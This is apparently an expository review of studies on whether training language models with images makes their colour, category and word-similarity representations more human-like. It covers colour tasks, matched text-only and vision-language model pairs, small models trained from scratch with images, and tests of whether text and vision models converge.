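The easiest task showed two copies of a colour chart, one of them tinted. GPT-5.4 and Gemini picked the untinted copy in all 24 pairs and always named the tint correctly. Claude also named every tint, but picked the wrong copy eight times. The researchers offer no firm explanation for this.

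In a harder task, models estimated the colour temperature of the light on a chart, which ranged from orange at 2,700 kelvin to bluish at 10,000 kelvin. One open-weight model, Qwen3-VL 32B, answered 5,500 for every image, which gives an average error of 1,922 kelvin. This error is a useful baseline because giving the same answer every time requires no information from the image.

| Model | Average error, standard chart | Average error, random colours |
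|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 715 | 1,417 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 978 | 752 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,056 | 1,793 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 1,922 | 1,922 |

The standard chart is common in photography, so a model may have learned what its patches should look like and judge the light from that. When the researchers replaced the patches with random colours, GPT-5.4's error doubled and Gemini did only slightly better than the constant answer, but Claude improved. Random patches also make the task harder in principle, because an orange patch could be an orange surface in white light or a white surface in orange light. People might do badly too, and few could express their answer in kelvin.

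The task closest to a similarity judgement showed three colour patches, A, B and C, and asked whether A differed more from B or from C. GPT-5.4 was right on 22 of 24 trials, Claude and Gemini on 21 each, and the four Qwen3-VL models on 18 or 19. The two differences were always at least four units apart on a revised version of the CIELAB colour scale, where a difference of about one unit is just noticeable, so the task did not test the finest distinctions people can make. With so few trials, the differences between the models could be due to chance.

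In another task, the models named the colours of eight patches under different lights. Even in neutral daylight, no model gave the expected name for more than three of them. The low scores may be partly due to the expected names, which came from a formula, because nearly every model disagreed with it about the same patches (yellow, purple and brown). Yue and colleagues acknowledge that without human results they can't say whether the models are worse than people.

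### Reading a plate as a colour-blind person

The Ishihara test for colour blindness uses plates of coloured dots that form a number. On one plate, people with normal colour vision see an 8, while people with red–green colour blindness often see a 3. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) tested six vision-language models on 25 of these plates. All six could explain the test's purpose and the different kinds of colour blindness.

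When asked to answer as someone with normal vision, GPT-4o read 90.5% of the plates correctly, and the other models scored between 0% and 71%. When asked to answer as a person with either kind of red–green colour blindness, no model scored above 24%. Several scored 5.9%, which is one plate out of 17. LLaVA-NeXT and mPLUG-Owl3 were correct only on the plate where everyone sees 12, so neither had given any answer specific to colour blindness. Giving the models a description of the condition or a worked example made little difference.

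Hayashi and colleagues conclude that the models know about colour blindness but cannot represent what colour-blind people see. The results support the first claim, but the second needs a comparison with people, which is missing. Someone with normal colour vision who knows all about colour blindness would probably also struggle to guess that a clearly visible 29 looks like a 70 to a colour-blind person.

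### Relating colours and measuring them

To judge that amber is closer to orange than to blue, a model needs information about how the colours are related, much of which is in text. To judge a patch in an image, it must also extract the colour from the pixels and pass it to the language model precisely enough to be useful. The vision encoder may lose some of that precision. Igali and Shamoi found that in encoders trained on images with captions, the match with human colour categories was high at the input but fell steadily through the layers. Encoders trained to fill in missing parts of images did not show this decline. The encoders also differed in other ways, but captions rarely mention exact shades, so training on captions does little to make an encoder preserve them.

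A model can compare the things it sees even when it measures them imprecisely. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), large vision-language models rated the similarity of photographs of rocks, and their ratings yielded dimensions that corresponded to human ones such as lightness, texture and colour. These models matched people better than CLIP-type encoders and image classifiers did. People likewise compare colours easily without being able to read off their hex codes.

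A model that scores poorly on measurement may therefore still have a human-like colour space, and one that scores well with hex codes may be unable to tell two real patches apart. But measurement does affect what a model can learn from images. If an encoder discards the difference between crimson and scarlet, the language model cannot learn that difference from more photographs of red things.

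## The same language model before and after visual training

Even if a vision encoder preserves the difference between crimson and scarlet, images can only change how a model handles those two words if visual training alters the language model itself. Researchers can test this directly with matched pairs, giving the same words and no pictures to a language model and to the vision-language model built from it. Any difference in the results must come from what the developers did after copying the original. This is the cleanest comparison available for large models, because very few groups can afford to train two from scratch.

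### How an image reaches the language model

In most of these vision-language models, a small network called an adapter connects the vision encoder to the language model. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) describe one example, Qwen2.5-VL, in *A Failure of Imagination*. Its encoder produces a vector for each patch of an image. The adapter converts these vectors, and the language model then processes them the same way as words. The developers first trained the encoder with a method like CLIP's. They then trained all three parts together to answer questions about images, and finally adapted the model to long videos.

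Text alone bypasses the encoder and the adapter, so what matters is how far visual training changes the language model's weights (its parameters). Some developers freeze these weights. Others use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original table of weights W and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide, so together they contain few adjustable numbers. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they have 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% as many.

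Even when developers adjust every weight, the model may still process text much as before. Its training rewards correct answers about images, and the model can improve those answers by learning to use the image vectors.

In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much visual training had changed three language models. (VLMs are vision-language models and LLMs are large language models.) The researchers gave the same 148 sentences to the versions of each model from before and after this training, and used RSA to compare the two versions' activations.

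| Matched pair | Weights adjusted | Further training | Similarity of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B | all | about 1.4 trillion text and image tokens | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek 7B and DeepSeek-VL 7B | all | about 400 billion tokens | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B and Idefics2 8B | LoRA | about 225 billion text tokens and 1.5 billion images | 0.95 |

Two unrelated models, Qwen2 and Mistral, had a similarity of 0.57. All three pairs therefore kept most of their original structure, and the pair with LoRA changed least.

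### What else changes

The further training included a lot of text. For Qwen2 and DeepSeek, it amounted to about a fifth as many tokens as the original training. A caption that mentions a yellow lemon on a blue plate states the lemon's colour, so a model could learn the colour from the caption alone. To isolate the effect of the pictures, researchers would have to train another copy of the language model on the same captions without the pictures. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model pairs lack this control.

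Developers may also change the instruction tuning, which had a larger estimated effect than images in Studdiford and colleagues' regression. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing models without instruction tuning.

A third complication is forgetting, since new training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) cites Molmo, a vision-language model that did worse than its original language model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the earlier work the paper reviews, more of the evidence suggested that visual training hurts performance on text-only tasks than that it helps. So if two models in a pair score the same, forgetting may have cancelled out a gain from images, and if the vision-language model scores lower, the cause may be forgetting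 rather than the images themselves.

### Knowing categories and using them

Earlier comparisons had found no substantial differences, according to Qin and colleagues, either in how models represent grammatical categories or in tasks that seem to need more grounding. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) describes a more encouraging result from a 2021 study by Sandro Pezzelle and others, in which vision-language models matched people's judgements of word similarity better than text-only models did, but only for pairs of concrete words.

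Qin and colleagues thought visual training might affect taxonomic knowledge, such as knowing that a dog is a canine, a mammal and an animal. They started with GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, and replaced each photograph with a written description of the scene. They then swapped the object in each question for a broader category. If the description mentioned a dog on a surfboard, for instance, the question might be whether the scene contained any mammals. Each question came with four others that named a wrong category, such as fruit, and a model scored only if it got all five right. Guessing yes or no at random would succeed about 3% of the time.

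The vision-language model did better than the original language model in six of seven matched pairs, all except LLaVA-1.5, even though the test included no pictures. Most of the models did little better than chance without the descriptions, so they had not simply memorised the answers from GQA.

The vision-language models might have learned more about categories or become better at using what they already knew. To separate these possibilities, Qin and colleagues asked the models directly whether, for example, a cat is a feline. In most pairs, the two models did about equally well. The two models in each pair also arranged concepts internally in almost the same way, with correlations of at least 0.95, and neither was noticeably closer to the hierarchy in WordNet.

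The researchers did find differences when the models had to apply this knowledge, and they examined these most closely in the Qwen2.5 pair. The similarity between the vectors for "dog" in the description and "mammal" in the question better predicted whether the model answered correctly in the vision-language model than in the text-only model. The vision-language model's activations also separated questions that named a right category more cleanly from those that named a wrong one. Qin and colleagues conclude that visual training mainly improved the use of existing knowledge. Similarly, GPT-3.5 used its information about redness in the odd-one-out task only after it was instructed to.

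However, images may not have caused the improvement. Vision-language models are also trained on many questions about scenes, which could help them with scenes described in words. The check for memorised answers doesn't rule this out.

Qin and colleagues do have some preliminary evidence that images matter. Qwen2.5-VL did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines. The estimated effect of visual similarity was 0.52 (standard error 0.19), compared with 0.23 (standard error 0.17) for the text-only model. The first effect is clearly different from zero and the second isn't, but the gap between them is only slightly larger than its standard error if we treat the two estimates as independent. Things that look alike also tend to have similar descriptions, so a text-only model could show some of the same pattern.

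### Experiential ratings and brain scans

Text-only models already represent categories better than other kinds of information. In *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) used a test that depends more on the senses. They compared the word vectors of several small models, using RSA, with people's ratings of 320 nouns on 48 aspects of experience, including vision, hand action and unpleasantness.

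SimCSE and MCSE allow an unusually close comparison because both started from BERT and were trained further on the same million Wikipedia sentences. MCSE was also trained on 83,000 photographs with captions. SimCSE's correlation with the ratings was 0.52, and MCSE's was 0.45. BERT itself reached 0.53 and also did better than VisualBERT, its counterpart with visual training.

The text-only models also more closely matched brain activity in 36 people who saw the nouns in a scanner. This advantage was smaller, but still present, for the more concrete words.

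Bavaresco and Fernández suggest that this kind of further training improves the vectors of whole sentences but worsens those of single words. But SimCSE had similar training without images and lost only 0.01, so the explanation would have to apply especially to training on captions. The choice of words may also matter, since half of the nouns name events, such as earthquakes, and the 48 ratings include many properties that a photograph doesn't show.

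Bavaresco and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the other study, which used brain scans of 16 people looking at 180 words. The words appeared either in sentences or with pictures, and vision-language models matched brain activity better than text-only models in both conditions. The sentence condition is the fairer comparison, because in the picture condition the vision-language models also received the pictures while the text-only models received only the word. In further tests, only some models, such as LXMERT and Idefics2, owed their better match to more human-like concepts learned in training. Wu and colleagues note that Idefics2 did not match brain activity significantly better than Mistral with sentences alone.

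Bavaresco and colleagues argue that seeing a noun on its own may not make people picture it, which could explain why the earlier comparison found no benefit. However, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the same recordings in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* and found no clear benefit with words in context either. On text alone, LLaVA was about as close to brain activity as Vicuna, the language model it was built on, and Qwen2.5-VL was about as close as Qwen2.5. The match improved when the researchers included the pictures, especially in a region next to areas for high-level vision.

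López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scan studies and concluded that training on several kinds of data reliably makes models match brain activity more closely. They count Ryskina and colleagues' study as support. But most of the studies supporting that conclusion scanned people while they looked at pictures or watched films, so multimodal models could have done better just because they received more of what people saw.

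### Reading the same sentences

Wu and colleagues gave only text to both models in each pair and to the people they compared them with. In the recordings they used, 52 adults read 148 sentences from five science articles while a scanner measured their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes.

The researchers tried to use the models' attention weights to predict regressive saccades, the jumps readers' eyes make back to earlier words. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier word when it processes a later one. For each of 7,421 pairs of words, they predicted how often each reader's eyes jumped from the later word to the earlier one. They fitted the predictions on four articles and tested them on the fifth.

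Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL predicted rereading better than their text-only counterparts, but the gains were tiny. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the models' word vectors, the score (a form of R²) rose by 0.0016 for Qwen2 and 0.0033 for DeepSeek. Idefics2 had no reliable advantage over Mistral, but its estimated gain of 0.0010 was not far below Qwen2-VL's, so the study can't show that LoRA prevented an improvement.

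For brain activity, the average difference within each pair was less than 0.002 on the arctanh scale. The researchers had treated anything within 0.01 as practically equal, and all three pairs met that standard.

An average over all sentences could hide a benefit for visual ones. Wu and colleagues therefore scored each sentence by the Lancaster ratings of its words for sight, then fitted this equation for each reader and each part of the brain's surface:

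D = α + βV + γL + error

D is the vision-language model's correlation with brain activity minus the text-only model's, on the arctanh scale. V is the sentence's visual score, and L corrects for its length. A positive β means the vision-language model does relatively better as sentences become more visual.

The average β was 0.0017 for Qwen2 and 0.0025 for DeepSeek, both reliably above zero. Qwen2-VL did worse than Qwen2 by 0.0014 in the least visual fifth of sentences and better by 0.0030 in the most visual fifth. DeepSeek showed the same reversal. But visual content explained only 2.0% to 2.8% of the variation between sentences, and the effect was not reliable for Idefics2 or for a smaller pair of Qwen2 models.

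An improvement mainly on visual sentences is better evidence that images matter than the rereading result is. Jumping back to an earlier word has no obvious connection with how things look, and further text training could easily improve predictions of it. It is harder to see why more text in general would help mainly with visual sentences, though captions might, because they consist largely of words for visible things.

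### Shapes described in code

Singh and colleagues tested whether visual training helps a model form something like a mental picture from text. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, and asked models how many of each shape a program would draw. Sometimes they also included the finished image. Each program listed the lines in random order, so a model that saw only the code had to work out which lines formed each shape.

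The researchers compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral Nemo with Pixtral, a vision-language model built from it. Both vision-language models did far better with the image than with the code. With the code, they did no better than their text-only counterparts, even with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

A model can solve the task by arithmetic, without picturing anything. Suppose a rectangle has corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 2) and (0, 2). As vectors, its bottom and right sides are (4, 0) and (0, 2). Their dot product is 0, so they meet at a right angle. If we move the top corners to (3, 2) and (1, 2), the shape becomes a trapezium. The right side is now (−1, 2), and the dot product is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −4, so the angle is no longer a right angle. Failure on the code may therefore reflect poor calculation or a lack of visual representation.

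The researchers also looked for visual structure in the models' activations. They trained simple linear maps to match each program's activations to the right image, represented by a vector from DINOv2, a vision network trained only on images. The vision-language models' activations were no easier to match than the text-only models'. The same was true for captions and photographs from COCO, a standard dataset. The COCO result matters more for concepts because the captions describe ordinary things and scenes.

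Singh and colleagues explain these results by what visual training rewards. To answer questions about an image, the language model has to learn to use the image vectors in its input, but it doesn't have to produce similar activations when it reads a description of the same scene. They call this weak multimodality. In strong multimodality, a model would also use what it learned from images to represent text.

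### Training a model to imitate itself

If this explanation is right, a different training goal should help. Singh and colleagues tried self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own activations under better conditions. They made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The teacher, whose weights stayed fixed, received an image. The student received only the code for that image, and its training adjusted its weights to reduce the difference between the two copies' activations:

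loss = (1 / Ld) Σ |s − t|²

Here s and t are the student's and teacher's activations in one layer just before the model would begin its answer, each scaled to length 1. The sum runs over all L layers, and d is the number of values in each vector. Neither copy received the counting question or the correct counts during this training.

Afterwards, the student usually did better on the code than both the original vision-language model and the text-only one. It had trained on scenes with up to four shapes, but it also improved on scenes with as many as eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples, and the student still did worse than the model did with images. Its MMLU score fell from 72.5% to 70.1%, which the researchers consider a small drop.

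The experiment shows that the language model can hold more of this information than ordinary visual training gave it. But it doesn't show that the student now pictures shapes. The teacher's activations contain information about how many shapes are in the image, so imitating them may have taught the student a good way to count shapes in this kind of program. Singh and colleagues also tested only one artificial task. Nobody yet knows whether the same method would make a model's judgements about lemons or hammers more human-like.

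### Little to add, or little passed on

Visual training made at most a small difference to how most of these large models handled text. One interpretation is that images add little that text doesn't already provide. This fits the results for categories, where text-only models already perform strongly. It may also explain the average results for reading, since reading a science article probably depends mostly on language.

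The other interpretation is that images contain useful information, but current training doesn't pass it to the part of the model that handles words. The shape-counting task supports this more directly, because the information was in the images, the models could use it when given the images, and a different training method transferred some of it to text.

But visual training could fail to help a model count shapes from coordinates and still teach it what a lemon looks like. To count the shapes, the model has to construct an unfamiliar scene, while to know what a lemon looks like, it only has to store what many photographs have in common. None of these studies tested the same model before and after visual training on the colour-based choices where text-only Llama 3 did worst, and where stored visual knowledge should help most.

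Across 77 models, the negative coefficient for image training suggests that it does harm, but the evidence from large matched pairs also doesn't confirm this. Visual training clearly made models less human-like in Bavaresco and Fernández's study, but those models were small and had learned from few images. The one sign that images help with visual content in particular comes from two pairs whose developers had adjusted all the language model's weights. This would fit if the benefit depends on how much of the language model visual training changes, but two pairs are too few to establish that.

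## Training from scratch with and without images

In a matched pair, visual training starts only after the language model has formed its concepts from text, and it adds new captions as well as images. Researchers can avoid both problems by training small models from scratch and controlling all their training data. But these experiments are limited in scale, and most use 100 million words or fewer.

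### The same captions, with and without pictures

In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) trained networks of about 70 million parameters on captioned photographs from the web. The training sets ranged from 4,300 captions (100,000 tokens) to 2.1 million (50 million tokens). For comparison, children hear around a million sentences in their first three years.

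Suppose a photograph has the caption "a yellow lemon on a blue plate". The text-only model learned to predict each word from the words before it. A captioning model did the same but also received a vector for the photograph. A word-labelling model used CLIP's training method to match the photograph with each word separately ("yellow", "lemon", "plate" and so on), without receiving the full sentence.

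The researchers compared the models' word vectors with people's ratings of how related 2,057 pairs of words are. They also tested whether a regression could use a word's vector to predict the features people had listed for it, such as "is edible" for "apple". With few captions, the word-labelling model did better than the text-only model on both tests. By 50 million tokens, the text-only model matched or outperformed it. At every size, the text-only model was also better at telling nouns from verbs and at recognising relations such as synonymy.

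The captioning model isolates the effect of images better than the word-labelling model, because it differs from the text-only model only in having photographs, while the word-labelling model also lacked sentences. Adding photographs made very little difference. The captioning model's relatedness scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the text-only model's, almost as high as the 0.96 between two training runs of the text-only model. The word-labelling model's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the text-only model's. So the photographs contained different information from the text, but little of it ended up in the captioning model's word vectors.

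The word-labelling model was more human-like on concrete words than on abstract ones, while concreteness made no difference to the text-only model. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation between word pairs. The word-labelling model did worse than the text-only one on verbs, perhaps because still photographs show little of an action.

The model trained with images also matched people less closely in how it related colour words to one another, which is surprising if images are supposed to supply knowledge of colour. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that people regard "red" and "green" as related because both are colours, whereas the model mostly captured the difference in how they look. If that is right, the model may have failed because people were judging how related the words are, and it might have done well if they had judged how similar the colours look.

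### Linking images to single words

The captioning model's failure could mean that images add nothing to captions, or that its training method was poor at combining the two. The same researchers tested a different method in *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2024). Their model learned to predict the next word and, at the same time, to match each word with its photograph:

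total loss = next-word loss + 0.3 × matching loss

They applied the matching loss only to the network's first layer and let that layer use at most the two preceding tokens. That layer's vectors still mostly represent single words. Later layers could then combine what the model had learned about lemons from photographs and from sentences.

This model beat the text-only model on word relatedness and semantic features at every dataset size, up to the full 50 million tokens. Matching whole captions instead of words, or matching at a later layer, generally gave worse results. The photographs and captions were the same throughout, so the benefit depended on how training linked them. Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about large models.

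The researchers also mixed captioned photographs with ordinary text, either self-published books or speech to children. They used 5 or 15 million tokens of text and half as many, equally many or twice as many tokens of captions. Here they measured perplexity on new text, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities p to the N words that actually occur:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln p]

Visual grounding lowered perplexity by around 5%, and the largest improvement was on concrete words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50, and a 5% improvement would lower that to 47.5. The visually grounded model's judgements about verbs were about as human-like as the text-only model's.

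This is the best evidence so far that images can make a language model's concepts more human-like when the text is the same. However, the relatedness test favours images because its creators chose words often used as image tags, so most are concrete nouns.

### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Captions are written to describe pictures, but parents often talk about things that aren't in view. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used video from a head-mounted camera that a child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired 600,000 frames from 61 hours of video with 37,500 transcribed utterances. The recordings cover about 1% of the child's waking hours.

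The model learned to match frames with the words spoken at the time. To test it, the researchers gave it a word and four images, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | 22 concepts, frames from the child's videos | 64 concepts, objects on a white background |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video and speech | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same data, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
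| CLIP, trained on 400 million web images with captions | 66.7% | 99.4% |

Shuffling which words went with which frames lowered the model's score to about chance, so the model needed the links between them. It learned many words from as few as ten to a hundred examples, but it got "hand" wrong because the parents mostly said the word when the child was playing with sand.

Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models can make meaningful generalisations from less input than they are getting. The results support this for familiar objects in familiar surroundings. With new photographs on a white background, the model scored above 50% on only 16 of the 64 concepts, so its knowledge of most of them did not extend far beyond the child's home. The number of hours also understates the help the model had, because the child had chosen what to look at and the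 transcripts had already divided the speech into words.

*On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Vong and Lake, 2026) extended the work to about 500 hours of automatically transcribed video from three children. With about 3.5 times as much data from the first child, accuracy on the 22 concepts rose from 56.9% to 63.2%. On a new set of 41 concepts, the best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score came from a child whose recordings often contained conversations between the parents about something other than what the child was seeing. Both the amount of speech and how often it refers to what is in view seem to matter.

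Neither study shows whether images make similarity judgements more human-like than text alone. Matching words to pictures tests reference, and a text-only model can't do that task. Vong and Lake also compared word similarities with people's, and found a closer match when a model learned to predict words as well as match them with frames. That shows a benefit from adding text prediction to visual training, not from adding images to text.

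### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, which is more than most children encounter by the age of 13. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) describes the first year with a separate track for models trained on images and text. The organisers supplied 2.9 million images with 50 million words of captions, plus 50 million words of other text. Three teams entered eight models, and none beat the organisers' own baseline models.

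The image-trained models also took the text-only tests:

| Model | Words of text | Images | Grammar | World knowledge | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT (winning entry) | 100 million | no | 86.1 | 58.4 | 75.7 |
| GPT-BERT, smaller training set | 10 million | no | 81.2 | 54.6 | 70.4 |
| Flamingo (best image-trained baseline) | 100 million | yes | 70.9 | 52.7 | 65.2 |
| LTG-BERT (best text-only baseline) | 100 million | no | 69.2 | 51.9 | 64.8 |
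| GIT-1vd125 (joint best image-trained entry) | 100 million | yes | 66.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

The best text-only entry, GPT-BERT, did far better than every image-trained model, even when trained on a tenth of the text. But its advantage came largely from a better way of learning from text, which nobody had combined with images. The two baselines are a fairer comparison, and they performed almost equally well. However, their designs also differ, and captions replaced half of the ordinary text in the image-trained baseline's data.

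Later entries tried to combine images and text better. *Looking to Learn* (2025) describes a model with a gate that sets how much the image counts for each word. After training, the gate gave images more weight for content words and text more weight for function words such as "of". In *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025), image-trained models did worse on grammar than text-only ones, and the researchers tried to fix this by averaging the parameters of the two kinds of model. Their models beat the baselines of earlier years. But according to the organisers' latest call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry in the multimodal track had beaten the organisers' baselines, and they have now merged that track into the text-only ones.

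In the challenge, images haven't yet made small models better at language in general. The results are much weaker evidence about concept spaces, because the text tests mostly cover grammar and comprehension. On world knowledge, where images might be expected to help, nearly every model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, with or without images.

### When images might replace text

Images may substitute for text when text is scarce and become redundant when it is plentiful. *Language with Vision* (2022) reached this view after finding that visual grounding substantially improved word vectors trained on small collections of text but was not necessary with very large ones. This could reconcile the results above with the success of large text-only models.

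Learning curves, which plot a model's score against the amount of training text, can separate this idea from its rivals. Suppose a text-only model's match with people after n million words is

S(n) = 0.8 − 0.4 × n^(−0.301)

With this exponent, ten times as much text halves the distance to the maximum of 0.8. If a fixed set of images is worth 9 million words, the model with images scores S(n + 9). We can subtract 0.03 if images also interfere slightly with learning from text, or add 0.05 if they instead contain something that text lacks. All these numbers are invented.

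| Words of text | Text-only | Images substitute for text | Images substitute but interfere | Images add something text lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 10 million | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 100 million | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 billion | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

If images only substitute for text, the curves for models trained with and without images meet but never cross. If images also interfere with learning from text, the curves cross at about 12 million words, and the text-only model stays ahead after that. If images add something that text lacks, the model trained with images stays ahead however much text there is. At 1 million words, the predicted benefit of images is large in all three cases, so researchers can't distinguish them with an experiment that uses little text.

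In the 2023 experiments, the text-only model caught up with the word-labelling model and may even have overtaken it, which looks as if more text can substitute for images. But the word-labelling model never saw whole sentences, so it couldn't learn from context however many captions it had. It would have stopped improving even if images contained something that no amount of text could provide. The 2024 model learned from both images and sentence context, and it kept its advantage up to the largest dataset tested, 50 million tokens. That advantage could be permanent, or more text could eventually eliminate it.

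The number of images also increased with the number of captions in the caption-only experiments, whereas the table keeps the number of images fixed. Adding more images could make an advantage last longer even if each image only replaced some text. The experiments with ordinary text varied the amounts of text and images more independently, but only over a narrow range.

### From small models to large ones

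Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, about 300,000 times as many as the largest model in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments. A word that makes up one in a million tokens would occur about 50 times in their largest training set, while a word a thousand times rarer would occur about 15,000 times in Llama 3's. If images help mainly with words that occur only a few times in the training data, few words would still benefit at that scale.

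But the text around a common word can still contain little sensory information. Llama 3 failed most often on odd-one-out choices that depended on colour, which suggests that even a very large collection may have little text about some properties. Images could then still help models learn about colour long after text alone was enough for them to learn categories.

Results from small models may also understate how much images can help. A network with 70 million parameters has limited capacity for visual detail, and the researchers kept its vision encoder fixed in most of their experiments. When they trained the encoder along with the word-labelling model, relatedness and feature scores improved, though the gain levelled off with more data.

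To find out which of these effects is larger, researchers would need to vary text and images separately across several model sizes, and score colour, texture and category separately. They would also need to compare each model trained with images to one trained on the captions alone and to another trained on the same images with shuffled captions, as in the study of the child's video. The comparison with shuffled captions would separate the effect of linking words to images from the effect of extra visual data. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a new competition for models that learn from images and language, but its aim is to learn from as little data as infants do, so it will mainly add points at the low-data end of the curves.

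## Whether text and vision models converge without joint training

If a language model trained only on text and a vision model trained only on images end up with the same similarity structure, then a large enough text-only model would learn most of what photographs could teach it about which things are alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed that models are moving towards such a shared structure as they improve. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects.

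### One world behind the pictures and the words

Huh and colleagues start from the idea that photographs and sentences both record the same events. They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions.

They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Some training methods produce vectors whose dot product approximates pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure behind Abdou and colleagues' simplest colour vectors, plus a constant:

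f(a)·f(b) ≈ PMI(a, b) + constant

If every event has exactly one picture and one description, pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the same for pictures as for descriptions, so both models learn the same similarities.

Real descriptions, however, leave out information. A writer may call both a crimson apple and a scarlet one "red", and no model can recover the difference from that word. Huh and colleagues accept that models can't fully converge when one kind of data contains information the other lacks. They suggest that the match between models would then rise only to a limit set by the information the two kinds of data share.

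One small test counted how often colours appear within four pixels of each other in photographs. These counts gave roughly the same layout of colours as CIELAB and language models' vectors for colour words. But neighbouring pixels often show the same surface, so similar colours will usually occur together. The test also doesn't cover the colours of particular objects, where text-only models do worse.

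If the hypothesis is right, a language model could acquire some visual grounding without receiving any images, and paired images and text might mainly reduce the amount of data needed. This is the compromise position from the older debate about whether text is enough.

### Counting shared neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give one the photographs and the other the captions. For each item, they find the k nearest pictures in the vision model and the k nearest captions in the language model, then count how many items appear in both lists:

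overlap = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k

Vᵢ and Tᵢ are the two lists for item i, and the sum runs over all n items. Suppose k is 3 and the pictures nearest to a lemon show a tennis ball, a canary and a lime, while the nearest captions describe a lime, an orange and a glass of lemonade. Only the lime is in both lists, so the overlap for the lemon is 1/3.

Unlike RSA, this measure ignores the order within the two lists and everything outside them. Huh and colleagues preferred it partly because the exact similarity between very different things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

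Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the language and vision models. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the highest score was well above chance but still small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a major difference.

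### Correcting for chance

Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a deeper model has more layers that could match well by chance. Longer vectors also raise the scores on some measures, even if the two sets of vectors are unrelated.

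To correct for both problems, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image and recalculated the best match each time. They then found the threshold τ that shuffled data would exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescaled the original score s:

corrected score = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

With a score of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.02, for example, the corrected score would be 0.14.

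Across 204 pairs of models, the correction greatly weakened the trend on measures that use all the distances. The correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which things are neighbours but not about how far apart things are. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise has "structure over geometry" in its subtitle.

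This narrower claim is less useful for this question because most comparisons of models with people use RSA or Procrustes analysis, which depend on distances between all the concepts. Two models could share many neighbours and still get quite different scores.

### More candidates and better captions

A small collection also makes agreement easier. If the collection contains only one other car, both models will probably choose it as a car's nearest neighbour. With thousands of cars to choose from, the vision model may pick one in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by searching for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections.

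| Comparison | Number of candidates | Overlap of ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model and language model | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| Vision model and language model | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Two vision models or two language models | 1 million to 15 million | 0.35–0.62 |

When the researchers instead set k to 1% of the candidates, so that it grew with the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. The models' broad groupings were similar, but their closest matches within those groups were rarely the same.

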